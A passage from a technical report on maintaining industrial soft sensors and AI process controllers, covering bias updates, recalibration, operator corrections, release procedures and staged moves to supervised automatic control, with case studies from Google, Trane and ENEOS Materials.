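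In *Practical Process Control Part 22*, King gives 0.35 as a typical *K* but considers the method flawed because it feeds the laboratory's random errors into the estimate. King prefers to plot the cumulative sum of the errors. Random errors produce a roughly horizontal line, while a lasting error produces a slope, which is the correction to apply. In King's example, the slope comes from the last six results. After six results, a *K* of 0.35 would still have made only 92% of the correction.

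On the column, the average of six residuals would have a standard error of 0.020 points. When the bias is updated with *K* = 0.3, random errors make it vary with a standard deviation of 0.021 points. A correction made with King's method is therefore hardly less noisy. The method's main benefit is that engineers leave the bias alone until there is evidence of a lasting error.

Bias updating remains more popular than retraining, according to Lawrence and colleagues. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* suggests that a bias update, without a new model structure, would have been a practical remedy for the refinery cracking unit whose advanced soft sensors drifted when operating conditions changed. Rockwell Automation's soft sensor documentation, *Lab Bias Tab*, recommends smoothing each update when a controller uses the estimate, so that the correction does not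 jolt the process. It also allows a full update after a change of product grade, when the old bias may no longer be relevant.

Adding a constant bias to a soft sensor's estimate can fully correct only a constant error. Suppose a new feed adds 0.10 points of impurity at full production but only 0.04 at half production, and the estimate does not reflect either increase. A bias learned at full production adds 0.10 points at every production rate, so the estimate is 0.06 points too high at half production.

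The update can also hide the effect of a failing instrument, so engineers should chart the residuals of the uncorrected estimates. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) adds a further safeguard by using only residuals that are at least a set number of steps old in the correction, so a sudden fault appears at full size before the correction starts to hide it. On the column, a delay of three results would give engineers a day to notice a failed thermometer, but the product would go uncorrected for that day.

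### Recalibrating the whole model

A bias update does not change how strongly the estimate responds to each input. Recalibration refits those responses, often on a moving window of recent data. For the column, a window of 90 laboratory results would cover the last 30 days, and each new result would replace the oldest.

*Monitoring Chemical Processes Using Judicious Fusion of Multi-Rate Sensor Data* (Wang and Chiang, 2019) shows how long a model can last without such maintenance. The paper's soft sensor estimated a product impurity from nine process variables, and the laboratory measured the impurity every 12 hours. Wang and Chiang built the model from four-year-old data and tested it on the most recent two years. After about 4,000 hours, or five and a half months, both its residuals and its *T*² (the measure of unfamiliar readings) exceeded their limits. When Wang and Chiang updated the model's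 means and variances as new data arrived, *T*² first exceeded its limit at step 4,733, while the residuals were still within theirs.

A model refitted on a short window adapts quickly, but the window contains few results and soon loses rare conditions. The column's 30-day window might include feed from only one supplier and no start-ups. *Data Quality Over Quantity* also points out that an input that barely moves has no predictive power. If the reflux has stayed between 19.8 and 20.2 tonnes per hour (t/h) all month, the data cannot show what 22 t/h would do. The window also contains the controller's reactions to falling purity, so refitting on it can reverse the apparent effect of reflux, as in MacGregor's distillation case. A model that chooses setpoints therefore still needs step tests.

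Plants recalibrate their models on a schedule or when a drift detector raises an alarm. For slow drift, *Slack More, Predict Better* gives daily and weekly retraining as example schedules. As rules of thumb, it suggests triggering retraining when a monitoring measure stays above its limit for several periods in a row, or when accuracy falls by a set percentage from a recent baseline.

Frequent adaptation does not always improve a model. *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data* (Khuat, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares three approaches on industrial bioreactors. A light-based instrument scanned the cell culture every 45 to 55 minutes, and staff measured samples twice a day. A fixed model learned from 34 earlier runs. An online model started from a single run of about 30 samples and changed with each new measurement. A just-in-time method built a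 new model for every prediction from the 30 most similar past samples.

The fixed model did very well when the new run resembled the earlier ones, and it reduced the need for daily samples. The two adaptive methods were better when the plant changed the nutrients and the feeding strategy. A simple combination of the models improved accuracy and robustness. For the column, these results support keeping a model trained on several years of data and giving more weight to a recently fitted model after a feed change.

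How long a model stays accurate can matter more than its accuracy on the first day. *Data Quality Over Quantity* cites a 2010 survey of Japanese industry in which maintenance, not accuracy, was the most pressing problem with soft sensors. It argues that plant staff typically prefer a slightly less accurate model that needs attention less often.

### Choosing which samples to label

Laboratory time is limited, so it makes sense to test the cases whose results would improve the model most. In active learning, a program uses the model to pick these cases, and a person labels them. The program usually picks the cases where the model's predictions are least certain.

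Suppose the column's laboratory can analyse one extra sample a day. If several models' predictions are usually similar but diverge when a new feed arrives, the program requests the sample then, because the result will show which model is closest and provide a training example from unfamiliar conditions for all of them.

This rule misses errors that the models share, because the program does not request a sample when they agree. Requested samples also overstate the soft sensor's usual error, because they come mostly from difficult conditions. The column's three scheduled samples a day should therefore continue, and engineers should calculate the usual error from those alone.

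### Learning from reviewed alarms and takeovers

Reviewed alarms can help engineers set an alarm threshold. The fault detector in the earlier example gave about 110 alarms in 10,000 hours, of which about 10 were real. Suppose operators reviewed them all, and a slightly higher threshold would have removed 60 of the false alarms and none of the real ones. With only ten real faults, this is weak evidence that the higher threshold would still catch real faults reliably. A threshold that misses one in five of the faults the detector now catches would still catch all ten about 11% of the time.

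The reviews also cannot show how a lower threshold would perform, because nobody examined the hours without an alarm. They can only support raising the threshold, so a plant that adjusts it from reviewed alarms alone will tend to make the detector less sensitive.

In the earlier takeover example, the operator restored the reflux to 20.0 t/h after the AI had cut it to 17.0. The operator's setting is an example of what to do when the column is already in trouble, which is valuable because the AI's ordinary data contain few recoveries. But the mistake happened earlier, so engineers should also review the cuts that led up to the takeover. If they label only the last minute before the takeover as bad, the AI may learn to recover from deep cuts without learning to avoid them.

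Takeovers are more useful for training a model to imitate the operator than for training one to predict the effect of reflux. In a predictive model's training data, they can strengthen the false link between high reflux and low purity seen in MacGregor's case.

Treating the absence of a takeover as approval is also risky, because the operator may have been on the phone or may have seen the same wrong estimate that the AI used.

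### Correcting an inspection system without retraining

Some models store examples, which engineers can edit directly. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, tested such edits on PatchCore, a visual inspection system that learns only from images of normal products. They designed the method for quality engineers who see the errors every day but have no machine learning skills.

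PatchCore divides each image into 784 patches, and a fixed neural network describes each patch with 1,536 numbers. A memory bank stores descriptions of normal patches. To inspect a new product, the system measures how far each patch in the product's image is from the nine most similar stored ones. The largest distance becomes the image's anomaly score, and the system marks the product as defective if the score is above a threshold.

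If the system flags a normal product, the engineer labels it "normal" and the program adds its patches to the bank. The recommended version adds only patches that differ enough from those already stored. If the system misses a defect, the program removes the five stored patches nearest to the image's most unusual patch. Either change takes effect immediately.

The researchers used MVTec AD, a public set of 5,354 images of 15 kinds of objects and materials with 73 types of defect. They split the test images 20 ways, each time using 70% for corrections and keeping 30% for evaluation. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a random defective item scores higher than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The baseline averaged 0.934 across all 15 categories.

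| Product | Bank from all training images: before → after corrections | Bank from ten images: before → after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 → 0.927 | 0.732 → 0.904 |
| Metal nut | 0.900 → 0.989 | 0.677 → 0.927 |
| Zipper | 0.877 → 0.928 | 0.750 → 0.864 |
| Screw | 0.870 → 0.918 | 0.467 → 0.671 |
| Capsule | 0.940 → 0.943 | 0.560 → 0.699 |
| Grid | 0.866 → 0.835 | 0.681 → 0.719 |

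With the full banks, only the first four products improved significantly, and the grid category became significantly worse. When the banks started with ten images, as on a new production line, 12 of the 15 categories improved significantly and none became significantly worse. Corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to an uncorrected full bank, but the screw category was still well short of it after all 90 permitted reviews.

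The gains came entirely from correcting false alarms. In a separate test on toothbrushes, correcting only false alarms helped as much as correcting both kinds of error, while correcting only missed defects did not help. Storing examples of defects in a second bank made detection much worse for two of the three products tested. A factory could therefore use the method to teach the system what normal products look like, but would need another way to teach it about defects it had missed.

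Training on corrections worked about as well as labelling all the available images, but required fewer labels. For toothbrushes, about 13 corrections with the unrestricted version gave an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.901 for the same number of randomly chosen images and 0.974 for all of the roughly 29 available. The order of review made no significant difference to the final result, so active learning had no lasting benefit over picking errors at random.

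In the experiment, the program took its answers from the dataset's labels instead of a quality engineer, so every correction was right. In a factory, one defective item labelled "normal" could add as many as 784 wrong patches to a bank that began with only 78. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their best result, the one from ten images, is also the most exposed to such mistakes.

They also found that, for some products, accuracy on the corrected images kept rising while accuracy on other images fell. A plant should therefore judge the system on images that nobody has used for corrections. It should also save a copy of the bank before each review session, since a change that takes effect immediately can do immediate harm.

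### Why corrections can mislead

Operators and inspectors usually review only the cases that a model flags. Suppose a camera model inspects 10,000 parts, with these invented results.

| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The inspectors find 150 defects among the 300 flagged parts. If the factory assumes that all the other parts are good, the model seems to catch every defect, although it really catches 75%. Retraining on these records teaches the next version to miss the same kinds of defects, because the factory has labeled the 50 missed defects as good.

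A random audit corrects the estimate. Suppose inspectors also examine 500 of the 9,700 unflagged parts, chosen at random, and find three defects. Each audited part represents 9,700 / 500 = 19.4 unflagged parts, so the estimated number of missed defects is 3 × 19.4, or about 58. The estimated catch rate is then 150 / 208, or 72%, close to the true 75%. For retraining, engineers can give each audited part a weight of 19.4 and each flagged part a weight of 1, and leave out the unflagged parts nobody examined.

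Three defects give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 93%. If inspectors audited 2,000 parts and found 10 defects, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 87%. At ten seconds a part, the smaller audit takes less than an hour and a half and the larger one about five and a half hours.

The laboratory's scheduled samples already provide an audit of this kind for the column, because their timing does not depend on the soft sensor's estimate. If engineers mix them with samples that operators request after an alarm, which do depend on the estimate, they will misjudge the sensor's usual error.

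A successful intervention can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose a model gives 20 warnings of pump failure, of which 15 are correct, and technicians replace the part every time, so no pump fails. A program that labels each warning by whether a failure followed will record 20 false alarms, and retraining on those labels will teach the model to ignore signs of real wear. Technicians can prevent this by examining the parts they remove and recording their condition. If nobody can tell whether a part would have failed, the right label for the warning is "unknown".

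The AI might forecast an impurity of 1.05% on the distillation column, and the laboratory might find 0.92% after the operator adds reflux. The forecast may still have been correct for the old reflux rate. Engineers can test it only against a model that accounts for the operator's change.

People also disagree about labels. Suppose two inspectors independently judge the same 100 parts and differ on 12. If they are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, each is wrong about 6% of the time. A model that disagrees with one inspector's labels on 5% of parts might therefore be making almost no errors. Having a second person check a sample of corrections shows how reliable they are, and a "not sure" option keeps guesses out of the training data.

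Finally, an operator may override the AI even when the model made no error. If an operator raises the reflux because the next customer requires 0.8% impurity, the AI's setpoint was right for its old target. The correct response is to change the target, because training on the override would teach the AI to use more steam for every customer.

### What to record with each correction

Engineers can tell these cases apart only if the record contains more than the corrected value. The following example uses the thermometer recalibration on the column, and its details are invented.

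| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Soft sensor version 12, bias +0.03 | Shows whether a later version still makes the error |
| Inputs | All readings at 10:05, with one thermometer marked "under maintenance" | Lets engineers repeat the calculation |
| Output | 0.75% from the model, 0.78% after the bias | Separates the model's error from the bias |
| Operator's action | Entered 0.90% and held the reflux at 20.0 t/h | Shows what affected the later result |
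| Reason | Instrument under maintenance | Separates model errors from faults and production goals |
| Eventual result | Laboratory value of 0.92% for 10:05 | Tests both the model and the operator |
| How the case was selected | Operator's suspicion | Keeps it apart from scheduled samples and audits |

This correction should not go into the training data as an ordinary example. The model gave a low estimate because a thermometer read 4°C too low, and training on the case would teach it to associate the false reading with 0.92% impurity. The record is more useful as a test of whether the data checks catch a disconnected thermometer.

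The system should store the inputs exactly as the model received them. Plant databases may compress old readings, and *Data Quality Over Quantity* warns that a stored value may be filtered or calculated instead of raw. King notes that laboratory systems often record the scheduled sampling time instead of the actual one. Pharmaceutical plants commonly avoid this with a switch at the sampling point that logs the time automatically.

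Operators will not keep such records for long if they get nothing in return. The pulp mill operators who worked with Hashmati and colleagues disliked a proposal to have them rate the AI's predictions. One said, "This type of feedback is only useful for the AI." They wanted to see that the model used their feedback and improved, and they preferred tools that also helped them run the process. The resulting design has a short comment form where the operator marks a prediction as higher than expected, lower than expected or as expected, and can add a reason and the sensors involved. The system automatically attaches the time period and the prediction.

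Giving corrections may also change how much people trust the model. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants reviewed a simulated system that found objects in images. Those who corrected the position of each object considered the system less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong, although its accuracy was the same for both groups. The effect did not appear when participants chose the words most relevant to a text's topic, a partly subjective task.

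Correcting an impurity estimate resembles the first task because there is a right answer. Some loss of trust could be useful in a control room where operators accept too many estimates, but it could also lead to needless overrides. Showing operators the soft sensor's error on scheduled samples would give them a fairer picture of its accuracy than their memory of the cases they corrected.

### Releasing a new version

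A retrained model can perform better on average but worse in the cases that matter, so a plant should treat it as new equipment. A reasonable release procedure has five steps.

1. **Check the data.** Engineers remove rejected laboratory results, confirm the sampling times, separate model errors from changes of goal, and save the exact dataset. They also check the laboratory's calibration records. *Data Quality Over Quantity* notes that laboratory instruments can drift slowly, and a model retrained on their results will drift with them.
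2. **Test on old and rare cases.** The test set contains results that nobody used for training or corrections, with separate scores for start-ups, unusual feeds and known instrument faults.
3. **Run the new version beside the current one.** It receives live data, but its output does not reach the controller.
4. **Approve it.** A named engineer compares the two versions, updates any limits that depend on the model's accuracy and tells operators what has changed.
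5. **Keep a way back.** The previous version stays ready to use, together with its bias and alarm limits.

The invented results below show why the second step needs separate scores.

| Condition | Laboratory results | Average error, current version | Average error, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 900 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| New supplier's feed | 70 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Start-up | 30 | 0.070 | 0.120 |
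| All | 1,000 | 0.042 | 0.037 |

The new version reduces the overall error by 12% but increases the error during start-ups by 71%. The plant could reject it, or use it only in steady operation and keep the current version for start-ups. *Data Quality Over Quantity* recommends judging an update against the model it would replace instead of an absolute standard, so even a mediocre model is worth installing if the current one is worse.

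Running the versions side by side may take longer than many plants expect. If the new version is closer to the laboratory value 60% of the time, the plant needs about 150 laboratory results to have an 80% chance of showing that it is better, at the usual 5% significance level. At three results a day, that takes 50 days. A one-week trial can reveal missing inputs and crashes but provides little evidence about accuracy.

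The trial also cannot show how the new version performs when the controller acts on its predictions, because the controller is still using the old version. Engineers can therefore allow only small setpoint changes in the first weeks after the release and keep the old version running alongside the new one. This keeps the old version's bias up to date, so engineers can switch back to that version at once.

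The plant should decide in advance what will trigger a return to the old version of the model, such as a CUSUM alarm or two start-ups with errors above 0.15 points. If the old version reads 0.90% when the new one reads 0.86%, an abrupt switch makes the controller respond to a jump of 0.04 points that never happened in the column. The control system can spread the difference over an hour, unless the new version is so wrong that the product needs protection immediately. Returning to the old version will not help if the errors come from a faulty thermometer that both versions use.

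Abbas and colleagues write that in regulated manufacturing a correction can take weeks to months of escalation, retraining and revalidation. If a model's errors are small, this delay may do more harm than the errors the procedure prevents.

### Continuous retraining without approval

A fully automated system avoids the delay by updating the model as new data arrive. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (Zhao, Yang and Wang, 2026) describes one for iron ore sintering, which uses heat to fuse fine ore into lumps. The program compares recent process readings with earlier ones. If they differ enough, it adjusts the model before the next prediction, making more extensive changes for larger differences. It also retrains the model on stored older samples to preserve what it learned from them, and corrects the remaining error when laboratory results arrive.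 Zhao and colleagues report that the system consistently predicted better than the methods they compared it with, on both plant data and a public benchmark.

Unfamiliar readings give early warning that conditions have changed, but the new product quality is not known until laboratory results arrive. Immediately after a sudden change, the only laboratory results available for retraining are from before it.

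For slow drift, unattended retraining has little advantage over approved releases combined with a bias update. Suppose the column's soft sensor drifts by 0.01 points a week. With monthly releases alone, the error would reach about 0.04 points. Adding a bias update with *K* = 0.3 would keep it below 0.002 points on average, apart from random error. Continuous retraining's speed helps mainly when the relation between the inputs and the impurity changes in a way that adding a constant cannot correct.

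Unattended retraining also carries any mistakes in the corrections into the model. A model retrained on the 20 warnings wrongly labelled as false alarms would give fewer warnings, leaving less evidence that the warnings had been right. Approval prevents this only if the engineer checks for such mistakes. An engineer who approves every version because the average error fell would let the same mistake through a month later. Frequent changes also make it harder for operators to learn where the model is weak.

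Zong and colleagues tested a compromise that leaves the approved model unchanged and adds a limited correction outside it. At the start of each operating period, a language model uses shift logs and maintenance records to estimate what kind of error is likely, such as a sensor offset or a slower process. The system then refines the correction using process readings and late laboratory values. When the evidence is weak or conditions are too unfamiliar, it shrinks the correction towards zero, which returns the predictions to those of the original model.

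On data from a mineral thickener, which settles solids out of slurry, this reduced the average error by about 20% under changes that the ordinary readings barely reveal. Just over half of that gain came from the late laboratory values. Replacing the language model's judgement with a neutral starting point reduced the gain by only about 3%, so the logs contributed little in this test.

The limits on the correction made it less effective under the hidden changes, where it reduced the error by 20% with the limits and 77% without them. But under changes that were visible in the readings, the limited correction reduced the error by 18%, while the unlimited one made it 9% larger than with no correction. Zong and colleagues have not yet tested the method in longer production with a controller acting on the estimates.

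For the column, engineers could let the program change the bias automatically within ±0.10 points and approve every other change to the model themselves. If the bias reached that limit, the program would stop updating it and alert an engineer. *Semi-supervised online soft sensor maintenance experiences in the chemical industry* (Lu and Chiang, 2018) reports a similar benefit from automatic updates in simulations with industrial data. The updates improved predictions and, when the original model was poor, also alerted engineers that it needed rebuilding.

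## Moving from advice to automatic control in working plants

Engineers need more evidence before letting an AI move valves or setpoints than before installing a new soft sensor, because the AI's actions change the process it predicts. They usually gather this evidence in four stages, which the table applies to the invented column.

| Stage | Who controls the column | Evidence needed to go on | What remains unknown |
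|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The AI controls only a computer model of the column | Stable control with different feeds, start-ups and faulty sensors | The effect of anything the simulator leaves out |
| Silent running | The operator and the conventional controller | Complete data, setpoints within limits, and an explanation for unusual ones | What the AI's setpoints would have done to the column |
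| Operator-entered advice | The operator, who enters the setpoints they accept | Good product with the accepted setpoints, and a review of the rejected ones | How the AI performs without an operator's approval |
| Supervised automatic control | The AI, while an operator watches | A measured benefit, few limit violations and a tested return to the fallback controller | How often rare failures occur |

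In simulation, the AI can make thousands of mistakes without spoiling any product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as brittle and dependent on accurate simulators, and warns that it can settle on a poor strategy without any sign of trouble. Engineers can train the AI several times from different random starting points. If the resulting controllers respond to the same feed change in very different ways, the engineers should find out why before installing any of the controllers in the plant.

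In silent running, the AI receives live data and calculates setpoints that nobody uses. At one setpoint every five minutes, the column's AI would produce 8,640 in 30 days. Engineers can look for missing inputs, setpoints outside the limits and changes they cannot explain. They should not require the AI's setpoints to match the operators', because an AI that always chose the same reflux as the operators would save no steam.

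When operators enter the AI's recommended setpoints themselves, the product's quality depends on their judgement as well as the AI's. Suppose they accept 2,970 of 3,000 recommendations and all the product meets the specification. If 10 of the 30 rejected recommendations would have spoiled the product, automatic control would have applied those 10. Engineers should therefore test the rejected recommendations in the simulator before switching to automatic control.

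At first, automatic control can run within narrow limits and only while an engineer is on site. A major change, such as a new feed supplier or a retrained model, is a good reason to return to an earlier stage for a while.

Most of the published detail comes from projects by Google, Trane and ENEOS Materials, which all kept people watching the AI. Their results therefore describe supervised automatic mode and provide little evidence about fully automated mode.

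### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began with a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling equipment. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. Google (2016) announced that DeepMind's AI had reduced the energy used for cooling by 40%.

The idea of direct control came from the operators' feedback. They had learned better practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but applying them took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

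Every five minutes, the cloud-based AI receives readings from thousands of sensors. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The AI discards combinations with low-confidence predictions, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies the operators' list of safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings against a separate set of constraints before applying them, which can catch a mistake in the first list.

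Operators can switch from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time. The system also switches automatically and smoothly if the AI violates a safety constraint. Keeping the conventional rules on site is particularly important when the AI runs in the cloud, because the data centre still needs cooling if the connection fails.

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in energy used per ton of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, compared with the sites' performance before AI control. They attribute the growth to additional training data, which rose from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the period. But this comparison also includes the effects of weather, server workload and any changes to the equipment. The published curve runs from September 2017 to July 2018, so no season appears in it twice.

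The 2016 figure is for cooling energy and the 2018 figure is for energy per ton of cooling, so comparing them does not show that advice saved more than automatic control. Google also deliberately kept the automatic system within a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for safety and reliability.

The system's present status is less clear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described it in the present tense in January but repeated the 40% figure from 2016, which is weak evidence of how it performs today. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be of little use for estimating what operators could save at their own sites.

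### The Trane experiments

DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane, which supplies building control systems, to test a similar system against a conventional controller over the same months. This comparison gives a much better measure of the AI's effect. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the results from two sites. One was a university plant that cooled several buildings, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

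Both sites cooled their buildings with chilled water. Chillers remove heat from the water with a refrigeration cycle, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The conventional controller followed fixed rules for switching equipment on and choosing setpoints. The AI could choose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps. It made each decision in five steps.

1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flows and whether each machine was running.
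2. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which satisfied 59 constraints on the actions themselves.
3. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest value of each reading covered by another 24 constraints.
4. It discarded every combination for which a predicted reading came too close to its limit.
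5. It chose one of the remaining combinations and sent it to the building's control system, which ran its own safety checks.

The process repeated every five minutes, and the AI had one minute to decide. The fourth step used the average of the ten predictions, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. For an upper limit *u*, a combination passed only if:

μ + σ ≤ *u*

The following invented example has an upper limit of 45°F (7.2°C) on the water temperature.

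| Settings | Predicted highest temperature (μ ± σ) | μ + σ | Predicted power (μ ± σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.8 ± 0.4°F | 45.2°F (rejected) | 290 ± 5 kW |
| B | 44.5 ± 0.2°F | 44.7°F | 305 ± 5 kW |
| C | 44.4 ± 0.3°F | 44.7°F | 300 ± 15 kW |

A would use the least power, but the filter removes it. The AI normally also adds the uncertainty to the predicted power, which gives 310 kW for B and 315 kW for C, so it chooses B. In 5% of decisions it explores instead, subtracting the uncertainty and picking at random with a preference for low results. This gives 300 kW for B and 285 kW for C, so the AI is more likely to pick C. At 288 decisions a day, it would explore about 14 times. Exploring supplies data on settings that would otherwise remain uncertain. The program retrained the networks every day.

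One standard deviation is a thin margin compared with the two used in the rule for the column's steam, and it doesn't account for any errors that the ten networks share. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the AI would meet the 59 constraints on actions but not the 24 on later readings, for which the sites tolerated a small amount of violation. The AI satisfied those 24 most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did.

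The conventional controller ran each site by default, and the AI could act only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the conventional controller if the AI broke a constraint by more than the tolerable amount or found no permitted action. DeepMind's team and Trane could also turn the AI off whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices. Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

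### Alternating days

The AI and the conventional controller ran each site on alternating days for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's settings could still affect the results. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

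AI control reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Trane had improved the conventional rules while preparing the sites for AI, so Luo and colleagues expect a larger saving over an average plant. The tests took place as the weather was changing between warm and cool, so they covered a range of conditions but not a full year.

Savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days the equipment ran close to its maximum capacity, so the AI had fewer choices to make. The savings also grew during the test, and the researchers suggest three possible reasons: more training data, software fixes and autumn weather. Results from October may therefore overstate what a plant would save in July.

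The AI saved some energy by running the cooling towers harder. This supplied colder water to the chillers, which cut their power use by more than the towers' power use rose. The conventional controller had used the same temperature setpoint for that water in all conditions.

The AI also learned to compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. The water supplied to the building had to be 45°F or colder, but the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the supply pipe. When the chiller was set to 45°F, the supply sensor therefore read 43°F, which was colder than necessary. The AI set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to the 45°F limit.

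That saved energy, but it could cause trouble if a technician later corrected the chiller's sensor. The same 47°F setpoint would then produce a supply reading of 47°F until the AI adapted or another check intervened. Recalibration can disturb a learned controller even though it makes the instrument more accurate. Plant staff should tell the people supervising the AI before recalibrating a sensor.

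### A model that ignored its own actions

The Trane project had no accurate simulator of either site, so the AI had to learn from historical records and from the real equipment. The records covered less than a year, during which the conventional controller's fixed rules had produced many of the same settings. The neural networks could therefore predict energy use well from weather and cooling load alone.

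The engineers discovered the problem by changing only the settings in the model's inputs. The predictions often stayed the same, so the model was useless for choosing between settings, even though its ordinary error looked good.

To detect this systematically, the engineers wrote tests based on expert knowledge and historical data. For example, two chillers used more power than one when the cooling load was about 200 tons (700 kilowatts of heat), but less at 800 tons. The engineers took a data point recorded with two chillers running, changed the number to one, and compared the change in the model's prediction with the change they expected. They eventually tested a few dozen such relationships and combined the errors into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to install a new model.

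The engineers improved the score partly by removing inputs. The model used 50 of the 176 available measurements, and different parts used different inputs, so a prediction of water flow depended mainly on the flow setpoint and a few related readings. Ordinary accuracy sometimes got worse, but the engineers accepted this to get a model that responded correctly to the settings.

The model had still not learned some relationships, including the effect of the number of condenser water pumps on total energy use. The engineers then trained it only on data from periods of AI control. The conventional controller had supplied about ten times as much data, but the AI had varied its settings far more.

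The Trane records varied too little to show the effect of some settings, whereas the records in MacGregor's distillation case made reflux appear to have the opposite of its real effect. A similar test could expose either problem on the column. Engineers would raise the reflux in the model's inputs by 0.5 tonnes per hour (t/h), keep the other inputs constant and check that the predicted impurity falls by about as much as it did in a step test.

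### Limits that were too tight

The facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other values, some measured and some chosen by the managers. The first list of constraints was too strict in several places.

Sometimes no action satisfied all the constraints, so the AI produced nothing. The engineers traced these failures to particular combinations of constraints and worked with Trane to correct them. They also compared the AI's decisions with the conventional controller's and found that the conventional controller had taken some sensible actions that the AI was not allowed to take. Trane agreed to relax those constraints. In other cases, both controllers were breaking a limit on a reading, which suggested that the limit was wrong.

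A plant could look for such mistakes before the AI controls anything. Suppose engineers apply the AI's proposed limits to 10,000 past reflux setpoints on the column. The limits would have rejected 400, but the product was good after 390 of those (invented figures), so some limits are probably too tight. The good results do not prove that all 390 setpoints were safe, so a process engineer should still review each limit before changing it.

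### The ENEOS Materials column

The Japanese distillation column that ran under AI control for 35 days is at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, using waste heat from other processes and steam to make up any shortfall. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), a presentation by the plant's control-system supplier, Yokogawa, reports that earlier attempts with model predictive control and rule-based automation had failed.

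The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, and a reinforcement learning program called FKDPP used it to learn to control the valves. According to Chai, the program needed only 30 to 40 learning cycles.

According to Yokogawa (2022), the engineers then used past operating data to check whether the AI's control was stable and what it did when problems occurred. They also used live data to check whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. Control Global reports that the team returned to training if the AI's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's valve settings and entered the accepted ones by hand.

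Before giving the AI direct control, the companies planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. The trial ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no reported takeover or off-specification product.

The operators were less comfortable than that record suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over, but the operators might have if they had not called first. A trial should record such calls, because they show when operators doubted the AI.

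The plant then shut down for scheduled maintenance, and AI control resumed afterwards. The staff interviewed by Yokogawa say the AI keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target, and they hope to reach 2%. They also say they have learned from the AI's valve movements, as Google's operators learned from the recommendations of Google's AI.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the AI changed. Yokogawa (2023) says the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant. The later interview describes a new, more stable version that began operating in April 2022, after the maintenance. Chai lists zero model changes, but also says the model learned the plant's new behaviour after a modification in the second year. The old model may have remained usable even though Yokogawa installed a better one. The difference affects how much maintenance a buyer can expect and how many hours of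 operation count as evidence for the current version.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, after nearly a year of further testing in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at the company, said in 2026 that the system had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

### What the 40% steam saving means

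Yokogawa reports that the AI reduced steam consumption by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not measure the change in the column's total energy use.

Suppose a column needs 10 units of heat, of which waste heat supplies 8 and steam supplies 2. Cutting the steam by 40% saves 0.8 units, or 8% of the total heat. If the column still needs 10 units, the AI has raised the use of waste heat from 8 units to 8.8. With these invented figures, a 10% increase in the use of waste heat produces a 40% saving in steam. The saving is still worthwhile because the plant pays for steam, but operators could not expect the same percentage from a column that runs entirely on steam.

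A second Yokogawa project produced smaller gains. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes AI control of the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant. Yokogawa again trained the AI on a simulator, then introduced it in three phases. In early results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, but the companies were still evaluating the system.

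### AI control as a standard function

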